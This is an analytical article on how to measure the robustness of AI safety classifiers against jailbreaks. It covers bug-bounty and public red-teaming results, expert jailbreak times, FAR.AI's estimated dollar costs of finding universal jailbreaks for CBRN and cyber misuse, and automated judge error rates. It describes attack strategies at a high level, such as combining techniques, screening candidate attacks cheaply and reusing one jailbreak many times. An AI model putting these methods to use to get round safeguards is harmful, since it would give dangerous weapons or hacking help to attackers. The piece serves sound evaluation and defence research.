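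The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that blocked chemical-weapons content. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to computing costs. On machine-generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to the 4.4% mentioned earlier. But participants in the bounty programme spent their 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, so that figure does not measure the robustness of the version with the low refusal rate.

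The success rates also depended heavily on whose attacks Sharma and colleagues used. A sample of the participants' own queries succeeded 14% of the time against the model with ordinary refusal training alone and 0.5% of the time against the model with the prototype classifiers. The 14% is far below 86%, probably because participants had reworded the questions to get past the classifiers, and the reworded questions drew out less harmful detail even from an unguarded model.

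In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

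Cunningham and colleagues raised the top red-teaming reward to $35,000 for Constitutional Classifiers++, the newer filter that combines a probe with a classifier. They compared the filter with three earlier designs, and the table lists discovery times and computing costs alongside the counts of high-risk vulnerabilities. Here, a universal jailbreak is one that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

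| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Time to find them | Added computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 27 hours, average of the four universal ones | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single large classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 100 hours, for the only universal one | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier before a large one | 5 in 569,000 | 33 hours, average of all five | 27.8 | 0.036% |
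| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1 in 198,000 | 30 hours, for the only one, which was not universal | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The times can't be used to rank these systems because they average different kinds of success. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the newest filter had the longest minimum discovery time, but it had only one discovery, and a minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries because it depends less on how much red-teaming each system received.

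Even that comparison can't rule out that the newest filter is no harder to break than the last generation, though the newest filter clearly uses much less computing power. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between campaigns.

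### What unsuccessful hours show

Suppose that every hour of red-teaming has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, whoever works it and however long they have been at it. The rule of three then applies to hours as it does to attempts. If nobody succeeds in H hours, the test puts a 95% lower bound on M, the mean time to a discovery:

M ≥ H ÷ 3

After exactly one discovery, the divisor rises to about 4.7, the value of x at which e^(−x) × (1 + x) is 5%.

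| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks found | 95% lower bound on the mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bounty programme | 4,720 | 0 | about 1,570 hours |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | about 780 hours |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,736 | 0 | about 580 hours |

The newest filter has the lowest bound because participants spent the fewest hours on it. A lower bound reflects the size of the test as well as the strength of the defence, so an evaluator can't use it to rank defences that received different amounts of red-teaming.

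The bound depends on the estimate of hours worked and on which jailbreaks are counted. Sharma and colleagues' interval for the hours puts the bound for the prototype anywhere from about 1,080 to 2,470 hours. One report on the prototype did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. It would have been just as useful to an attacker, though, and counting it lowers the bound to about 1,000 hours.

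### Why the discovery rate isn't constant

Attackers learn, and all four successes in the public demonstration came in the last two of its seven days. Without learning, and with effort spread evenly over the week, the chance of this would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have brought in more people, but even if nobody had started before then, the chance would be (2/5)^4, or about 2.6%. The successes may also have come late partly because participants had to get through eight levels, which takes time however skilled they are.

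The H/3 bound can be badly wrong when attackers need time to learn a system and many people each work on it only briefly. The 183 active participants in the bounty programme spent an average of 26 hours each. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to understand a system and then finds a universal jailbreak after another 10 on average. If all 183 people stop at 26 hours, none of them succeeds, and the formula puts the mean time above 1,570 hours when the true mean is 50. Some participants no doubt worked much longer than average, but 4,720 hours spread across many people is still weak evidence of what one person could do in a few hundred.

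Attackers also differ in skill. If one person in 200 can break a system within 26 hours and nobody else can break it at all, a group of 183 has about a 40% chance of including no one who can. An evaluator worried about this can count people instead of hours. If all 183 people fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with similar effort. This bound needs no assumption about learning, but it is much less reassuring than 1,570 hours, because 1.6% of 10,000 attackers is 160 people.

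Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in their bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the design that put a small classifier before a large one. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find one, although it took them considerable effort and automated tools.

Incentives affect who takes part and what they look for. Anthropic's bounty programme paid about $20 per estimated hour. In the demonstration, the advertised prize for a universal jailbreak was $20,000. Participants spent 3,700 hours in total and found one, so the prize came to about $5.40 per hour. This may be enough for people who enjoy the challenge, but someone who already has a good jailbreak and a use for it has little reason to hand it over.

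Participants also had reason to seek high scores rather than useful answers. Many of the best reports on the prototype reworded a harmful question until it looked innocent, or drew out very long answers that earned points for general technical detail. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Participants could also claim their reward with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had less reason to improve a jailbreak further. Some people may have joined only for free access to the model. To exclude them, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time.

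Other features of these tests made success easier than it would be in a real attack. The demonstration had an automated grader that told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and patch the weaknesses those users found. These features make the measured hours underestimate the time a real attack would take. A shortage of skilled or motivated participants has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

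Automation lets an attacker do more in an hour. Participants sent Constitutional Classifiers++ about 114 queries per estimated hour, or one every 32 seconds, and a program could send far more. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a program, an attacker may need very little labour to break a system that used to take an expert days. Hours measured before the program existed would then greatly overstate the effort an attack requires, which is one reason others, such as FAR.AI in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimate the cost in dollars.

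### One expert or a crowd

The AI Security Institute also measures how long its own experts take to break a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that an expert red-teamer needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which fits this ratio. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

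The newest published time is about six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took that long to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. The earlier 7-hour result concerned a different kind of harm, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving. Other researchers have also continued to find universal jailbreaks, including one that drew help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

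The kind of harm can matter almost as much as the choice of model. In one system Davies describes, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, roughly 30 times as long as the 10 minutes or so needed for other harmful requests. Developers concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few subjects, so a time to jailbreak means little unless the evaluator also names the subject. Davies attributes the improvements to developers' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

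A single search time is also a very noisy measurement. If discovery rates were constant and the institute timed one search on each of two equally strong systems, the times would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The chance that either search takes at least r times as long as the other is 2 ÷ (1 + r). Searches by experienced people are probably less random than that, so the 40-fold increase likely reflects a real improvement, though its exact size is much less certain.

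The seven hours for one expert and the 3,700 hours for a crowd are different quantities, so the gap between them may not reflect a large difference between the defences. The crowd's total includes the time of everyone who failed, while the expert's covers only one person who succeeded and was probably among the best in the world at the task.

Both quantities are available for Constitutional Classifiers++. Participants spent 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it spent only 30 hours. One explanation is that all participants were equally able and this one was lucky. Another is that a few people could break the filter in about a week of work and the rest never would. These explanations imply very different risks from a skilled attacker, and one discovery isn't enough to tell which is right. Averaging the times of people who succeeded doesn't solve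 the problem, because it leaves out everyone who might have succeeded later, whose times are censored like those of the targets discussed earlier.

A developer who fears a small, expert group should therefore measure expert time, using the tools such a group would have. The crowd's average is more useful for estimating how soon someone will succeed. If n people attack independently at the same constant rate, the first success comes after an average of M ÷ n hours of work by each of them. Suppose M is 3,700 hours and 1,000 people each spend an hour a week attacking a deployed model. Any one of them would need about 71 years on average to find a universal jailbreak, but the group would find one about every four weeks.

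## The price of finding one reusable jailbreak

A universal jailbreak may take a skilled person days to find, but anyone who has it can use it again in seconds. Breaking a safeguard this way has a discovery cost, which the attacker pays once, and a reuse cost, which the attacker pays for every question. If discovery costs D, each use costs u, a share r of uses succeeds and the attacker wants m answers, then:

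average cost per answer = D ÷ m + u ÷ r

Suppose finding a reusable jailbreak costs $278, each use costs 10 cents, and three out of four uses succeed. A single successful answer then costs about $278, but the average cost per successful answer falls to about $2.91 for 100 answers and about 16 cents for 10,000.

An evaluator who counts every harmful answer as a success can therefore get almost any cost per success by reusing one jailbreak more or less often. For example, in the Gray Swan competition described earlier, attacks that had already worked once succeeded far more often than participants' attempts overall.

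If the person who finds a jailbreak publishes it, everyone else pays only the reuse cost. A developer can patch the weakness, which forces attackers to pay for discovery again. In the example above, a patch that arrives after 100 answers instead of 10,000 makes the average cost per answer about 18 times as high, even though the jailbreak was no harder to find.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its draft system for rating jailbreaks gives separate scores, each from zero to three, for how easy a jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to deploy, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

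### FAR.AI's search

The most detailed public estimate of the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak comes from FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) in June and July 2026. They estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

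The researchers built each attack from a collection of 67 techniques, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. A core technique carries the harmful request, and optional ones change how the prompt looks or add text around it. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so they tested two samples. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

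All of these were static attacks, fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

The full test set had 72 harmful requests per domain. Half were technical questions that experts had reviewed, and half were less technical but plainly harmful. Running every attack on every request would also have been too expensive, so each attack had to pass through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

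| Stage | Requests per domain | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75% |

An attack that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. It had to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
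|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These totals count an attack once if it was universal in at least one domain. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal attacks. The real totals could be somewhat higher because the automated judge missed some successful answers.

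Timm and colleagues report that expert guidance yielded roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random sampling. But the expert's sample was half the size, so the difference per attack was larger. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Finding one universal jailbreak would therefore take an average of 1.3 attempts on Grok or 2.2 on Gemini using the expert's list, compared with about 16 or 56 using random attacks. The $58 and $278 costs are for random search, which a skilled attacker would have no reason to use. The expert had not tuned the list to any model or domain, so a more focused list might do even better.

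The expert's attacks worked best where the random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and domains. This suggests that expertise mostly made the attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search could also find. Expertise also made the jailbreaks more reusable. Many of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more domains, while most from the random search worked in only one.

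Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Expert-guided search found 10 for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model was at least as vulnerable in every other domain. This agrees with the AI Security Institute's experience that safeguards against biological misuse take much longer to break than other safeguards.

The $58 figure for Grok is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal attack for biology. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates this result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information in every domain tested.

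An attacker who will accept help from any of these models can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. If the models are equally capable, the cost of getting help is the cost of jailbreaking that one, and strengthening the safeguards on Claude or GPT does not raise it.

### FAR.AI's objection to its own average

The $58 and $278 are the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues object to these averages because a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, not hundreds, and because many of the jailbreaks found may be minor variants of one another.

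The first objection is weaker than it looks. As explained earlier, if an attacker tests attacks in random order, the average cost per success equals the average spent up to the first success, apart from what the evaluator spends on confirming the extra successes. The average would be wrong for an attacker whose attempts became more effective over time, but the formula that Timm and colleagues propose instead also assumes a random order.

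Near-duplicate jailbreaks are a more serious problem. Suppose two models each have ten universal jailbreaks. On one model, all ten use the same idea with different wording, and on the other they use ten different ideas. The average cost is the same, but a single patch might fix the first model and leave the second with nine weaknesses.

### The corrected price

To address these objections, Timm and colleagues calculate what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. Their attacker takes attacks from the pool one at a time, tries each on a few requests, and tests it fully only if it looks promising. The attacker stops at the first one that passes the full test. For each model and domain:

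price = cost per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried × redundancy

The cost per attempt comes from the number of tokens used and the developer's published prices. It excludes the attacker's labour and the cost of building the attack toolkit, so FAR.AI treats the result as a guide to relative difficulty, not as an estimate of what an attacker without its tools would pay.

The attempts per attack depend on how many attacks pass the first screen. The attacker tries each attack on eight requests and keeps it if at least four succeed. A surviving attack then gets 95 more attempts, which brings the total to 103. If s is the share of attacks that survive:

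attempts per attack = 8 + s × 95

If 7% survive, the attacker makes an average of about 15 attempts per attack instead of 103.

The 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to tell an attack with a true success rate of 75% from one with a rate of 85%. A test should have at most a 5% chance of accepting the weaker attack and at least an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. The number of attempts needed is:

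[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 103

But the formula's pass mark doesn't match this calculation. It passes an attack that succeeds on 78 of the 103 attempts, just over 75%. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 75% would reach that mark nearly half the time, not 5% of the time. Limiting that chance to 5% would require a pass mark of about 85.

Timm and colleagues also adjust each attack's measured success rate before they calculate its chance of passing. They treat rates of 50% or less as zero and rates of 90% or more as 100%, with a sloping line in between. After the adjustment, a measured rate of 75% counts as about 74%, which lowers the chance of passing to a little over a third, still far above 5%.

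The number of attacks tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are. Each attack gets a weight, w, which is its chance of passing the screen multiplied by its chance of passing the full test. Adding up the weights gives the expected number of successes in the pool:

attacks tried = number of attacks in the pool ÷ sum of all w

If the weights of 1,000 attacks add up to 20, the attacker expects to try 50.

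The last term, redundancy, raises the price when the successful attacks resemble one another. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every attack uses. If n successful attacks have equal weights and each pair has an overlap of ρ, the term simplifies to:

redundancy = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

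Ten successful attacks with no overlap have a redundancy of 1, so the price doesn't change. The redundancy rises to 2.8 if the attacks overlap by 20%, and to 10 if they are identical.

This correction is hard to justify for the attacker that the formula describes. If 10 of 1,000 attacks work, someone who picks from the 1,000 at random will need about 100 tries, even if the ten are identical. The formula gives 1,000 tries in that case. Overlap does matter for other questions. Ten versions of one idea are weaker evidence than ten different ideas about what another attacker's collection would contain, and a developer can probably block them together. An evaluator could report the overlap separately instead of multiplying the price by it.

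### Corrected prices by domain

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screening | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
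| Claude Fable 5, either way | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, either way | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The correction can change the price substantially. FAR.AI's launch announcement puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, a simple average, while the corrected price is $206. Screening has almost as large an effect, since an attacker who fully tests every attack pays 5 to 11 times as much as one who discards weak attacks early.

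Timm and colleagues then varied the settings in their formula to see whether the ranking of models would change. These are the median prices across the five domains for different sizes of screen:

| Requests in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 | over $14,200 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 | over $13,900 |
| 8 | $164 | $393 | over $14,200 |
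| 30 | $323 | $979 | over $14,200 |

Grok was the cheapest to break at every setting, followed by Gemini. A screen of one to five requests cost the attacker the least, so even the corrected prices are slightly higher than what a careful attacker would pay.

The price also rose roughly in proportion to the size of the full test, which Timm and colleagues varied from 21 to 441 attempts. Surprisingly, requiring a higher success rate made a universal jailbreak cheaper to find. Fewer attacks meet a stricter standard, but under the formula, confirming them also takes fewer attempts, about 25 at a standard of 90% compared with 142 at 60%. Part of the price therefore comes from statistical confirmation, which an attacker with only a handful of questions might skip.

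This analysis supports the ranking only for the one pool of attacks it used. A different pool could affect some models more than others, since replacing random attacks with the expert's made success 12 times as likely on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

### What the $14,200 bound means

When no attack in the pool is universal, the sum of the weights is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues replace the sum with about 3, using the rule of three. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of this kind would work, so an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average. At 103 attempts per attack, that is about 34,400 attempts, so a price of $14,200 implies about 41 cents each.

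The calculation puts a lower limit on average spending, although the paper says an attacker "will have to spend at least" that amount. A lucky attacker could pay far less. If the average is exactly $14,200, someone with $1,500 has about a 10% chance of success. If 1,000 people each test a single attack, at about $42 apiece, about three of them should find a universal jailbreak, which they could then share with the rest.

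The limit also applies only to this pool, not to techniques outside it. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so a limit of three in 1,000 still allows for as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. An attacker who knows which combinations to try first could do better than the average for random search.

It is also unclear how FAR.AI arrived at $14,200. The same figure appears for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, and for attackers with and without screening. According to the formula, it should vary with the price per attempt and the amount of screening. Timm and colleagues don't explain why it doesn't.

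Screening alone should cut the bound to about a thirteenth if almost no attacks pass the screen, because an attacker then makes about 8 attempts per attack instead of 103. The bound should also rise about thirtyfold as the screen grows from 1 request to 30, but the published bound rises only from $13,900 to $14,200. Assuming that nearly every attack passes the screen would produce such a small rise. That assumption would be reasonable for an attack already known to be universal, but not for the failed attacks that make up most of the search.

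The price per attempt is a second problem. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok at an average of $58 each, so it cost about $3,650. Its first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so the average attempt cost at most 9 cents. At that price, Grok's bound for biology would be about $3,100 without screening and about $240 with it. For biology attempts to average 41 cents, they would have had to account for about 90% of the money spent on Grok, although they made up only a fifth of the first-stage attempts. One explanation is that FAR.AI used a single price per attempt for every model, perhaps that of a more expensive one.

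The published results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't include the total spent, so their bounds can't be recalculated in the same way. If 41 cents per request is right for them, the bound for an attacker who screens is about $1,100. The earlier rule, that a test without successes supports a minimum cost of a third of what the evaluator spent, gives the same figure, since screening 1,000 attacks on eight requests each would cost about $3,300.

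With a lower bound of $1,100, Claude and GPT would still be harder to break than Grok and Gemini, but by a much smaller margin. FAR.AI describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares Grok's uncorrected average of $58 with the corrected bound of $14,200. When both prices are corrected, the gap exceeds a hundredfold only for Grok in the chemical domain and in the radiological and nuclear domain. A bound of $1,100 would reduce the gap to between about 2 and 11 times in the domains where random search broke Grok or Gemini. These are minimum gaps, because the true cost of breaking Claude and GPT could be far above any of the bounds.

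### Jailbreaks from outside the pool

Other attackers have broken both of the models that withstood FAR.AI's tests, although not always with a universal jailbreak. AI Frontiers reported the universal jailbreak mentioned earlier, which got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's bound, since nobody has published what the jailbreak cost to find and it may have used techniques outside the pool. But it does show that a search with no successes in the cyber domain didn't mean no universal jailbreak existed.

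Methods that adapt to the target are the most likely to find a reusable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues note that static attacks tend to stop improving against the strongest safeguards, where adaptive methods can be particularly effective, though each search costs much more. Human experts also adapt to the target. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the six hours that the AI Security Institute's team spent breaking a recent ChatGPT model cost about $1,200, well below $14,200.

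The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is weaker. In June 2026 a widely publicised jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic withdrew it. The security company F5 reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, so its results apply to the strengthened version.

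Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests that the AI security company 0DIN ran before the withdrawal. On Fable 5's first day, 11 jailbreaks that were already known to 0DIN worked on it, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't show that any of the 11 was universal. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, so a model can have dozens of known jailbreaks and still pass a test that counts only universal ones.

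FAR.AI's July prices may also be out of date, because all four developers have since released newer models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank Grok 4.7 third for security, which suggests its developer may have fixed some of Grok 4.5's weaknesses, although F5's tests differ from FAR.AI's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models, including several released after FAR.AI's tests. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

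These rates don't give the price of a universal jailbreak, because they don't show whether an attack that works once will work on other requests. The tracker also found that both kinds of safeguard weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Even if a single attempt rarely succeeds, someone who keeps trying could still find a jailbreak cheaply.

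## What counts as a success, and how errors distort low rates

The attack success rate and the expected cost per success both depend on which answers are counted as successes. When successes are rare, misjudging a few answers can change either measure severalfold.

### How a judge decides

The simplest judge looks for phrases such as "I cannot provide" and counts any answer without one as a success. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) points out that this method checks only whether the model refused, and an answer that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing harmful. Many evaluators therefore have a language model read the answer.

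FAR.AI's judge, which produced the jailbreak counts in the previous section, consists of three automated evaluators running on GPT-5.4-mini. Each gives an answer a score from 0 to 1:

- The compliance score measures how fully the answer does what the harmful request asked, and has to reach 0.75.
- The relevance score measures how closely the answer addresses the attacker's original goal, and also has to reach 0.75.
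- The harmful-content score is the share of a prepared list of harmful details that the answer contains, and has to reach 0.5.

An answer counts as a success only if it reaches all three thresholds. The last threshold is lower because the lists are deliberately broad, and an answer can be dangerous without covering everything on them. Timm and colleagues compiled each list from up to ten answers by a jailbroken open model, so a harmful answer that takes a different approach might score too low.

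To find out how often the judge was wrong, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. They weren't experts in the subjects, so they decided whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. The team then re-examined the 84 answers on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict. The final counts were:

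| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 188 | 8 |
| Judge: failure | 58 | 346 |

The judge's false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, here 8 of 354, or 2.3%. (This is separate from a classifier's false-positive rate, which concerns harmless requests.) Its false-negative rate is the share of successful attacks that it misses, here 58 of 246, or 23.6%. Both figures are probably a little too low, because the second review couldn't catch cases where the judge and the first labeller had made the same mistake.

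### Correcting the rate

Let t be the true success rate, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate. The judge's count includes the successes it catches and the failures it misreads:

observed rate = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With FAR.AI's error rates, and attempts that cost $1 each, it gives:

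| Observed rate | Corrected rate | Apparent successes that are real | Apparent cost per success | Corrected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 98% | $2.00 | $1.55 |
| 20% | 24% | 91% | $5.00 | $4.19 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 79% | $10.00 | $9.62 |
| 5% | 3.6% | 56% | $20 | $27 |
| 3% | 0.9% | 24% | $33 | $106 |
| 2.3% | 0% | none | $43 | no finite value |

This judge makes defences look weaker than they are when the true attack success rate is below about 9%, and stronger when it is above that. Even a perfect defence would appear to fail 2.3% of the time. Its apparent cost per successful attack would be about $43, and improving the defence further could not raise that figure.

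The correction depends on the judge's error rates, which may differ from one test to another. Of the 600 answers, 400 came from two models that attacks often broke, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues chose those 400 so that the judge had marked about half of them as successes. Among the answers that the judge had marked as failures, 28% were really successes. Suppose that in an ordinary test of these models the judge marked only 10% of answers as successes, and each kind of verdict was wrong as often as in the sample. The true success rate would then be about 35%, and the judge would miss about 72% of successes instead of 23.6%.

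The other 200 answers were a random sample from two models that attacks rarely broke, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judge wrongly marked two of them as successes and made no correct success calls, giving a false-positive rate of 1% (95% interval about 0.3% to 3.6%). This is a better guide to the judge's false-positive rate on a well-defended model than the pooled 2.3%.

Missed successes matter more when an attack must work on most requests to count. If FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would be credited with the 54 successes needed to count as universal only about two-thirds of the time. For biology, where the judge missed a third of successes in the sample, such an attack would reach that threshold less than 10% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because hundreds of attacks did pass, which suggests that the judge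 misses fewer of the successes that strong attacks produce. Even so, the missed successes are a reason to be cautious about the finding that random search found no universal jailbreak for biology.

### When successes are rare

False positives accumulate when an attacker can retry. If a judge has an independent 2.3% chance of mislabelling each failed attempt as a success, a perfect defence tested with 100 attempts per request would appear to fail on 90% of requests.

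Suppose an evaluator makes 10,000 attempts on a defence with a true success rate of 0.1%. The judge correctly labels about 8 of the 10 real successes, but also labels about 230 failures as successes. The observed rate is therefore 2.4%, or 24 times the true rate. At $1 per attempt, the apparent cost per success is $42, while the true cost is $1,000.

The formula can't recover the true rate here. The 95% interval for the judge's false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so an observed rate of 2.4% is consistent with any true rate from zero to about 1.7%. But a person can read all of the roughly 238 apparent successes, which is much less work than reading 10,000 answers. If the reviewer correctly rejects the false ones, about 8 successes remain and the estimated cost is about $1,300. Correcting for real successes that the judge missed brings the estimate back to about $1,000.

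Human reviewers make mistakes too. In FAR.AI's sample of 100 answers from GPT-5.5, the first labellers marked five as successful jailbreaks. The judge had marked two others, and the blind second review rejected all seven. The success rate would therefore have been 5% using a single person's labels, 2% using the judge's, and zero using the final labels. When successes are this rare, at least two people should independently review every apparent success.

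Reviewing apparent successes doesn't reveal the successes the judge missed. In the example, about 2 missed successes are among more than 9,700 answers marked as failures. A reviewer who read 300 of those answers and found no missed successes could conclude only that they made up less than about 1%, a bound ten times the rate the evaluator is trying to measure. The evaluator can better estimate the judge's false-negative rate by testing it on answers already known to be harmful, such as those from a model without safeguards, though jailbroken answers may be harder for the judge to classify.

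How much a single success proves depends on the question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a 520-prompt test used to judge whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.1% or 0.05%. One harmful answer in the test multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 1.54. A reproduced success is much stronger evidence that the model can produce the harmful answer at all. In Kaur's formula, it multiplies the odds that the model can do so by 1 ÷ ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would falsely report a success.

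With FAR.AI's judge and a single attempt, ε is 2.3% and the odds rise by a factor of about 43. But if the evaluator makes 100 attempts and reports a success when any of them is judged successful, ε is 90% and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.1. Rerunning the successful attack and having people check the answers lowers ε again.

### Comparing rates from different studies

A success rate can change even if the model stays the same. Kaur lists four other things it depends on: how testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the threat model, and how testers sample prompts and answers.

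In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. They found that published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

One study reported that a new attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established attack. But the new attack generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established attack generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which attack is better.

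Repeating a request can work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing about 50 tries per request, and the best succeeded on 88% of requests to a smaller Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 requests without a jailbreak, took 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more varied, and got a success rate of 83%. They used a different judge, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the 17 jailbreaks had scored below 60%.

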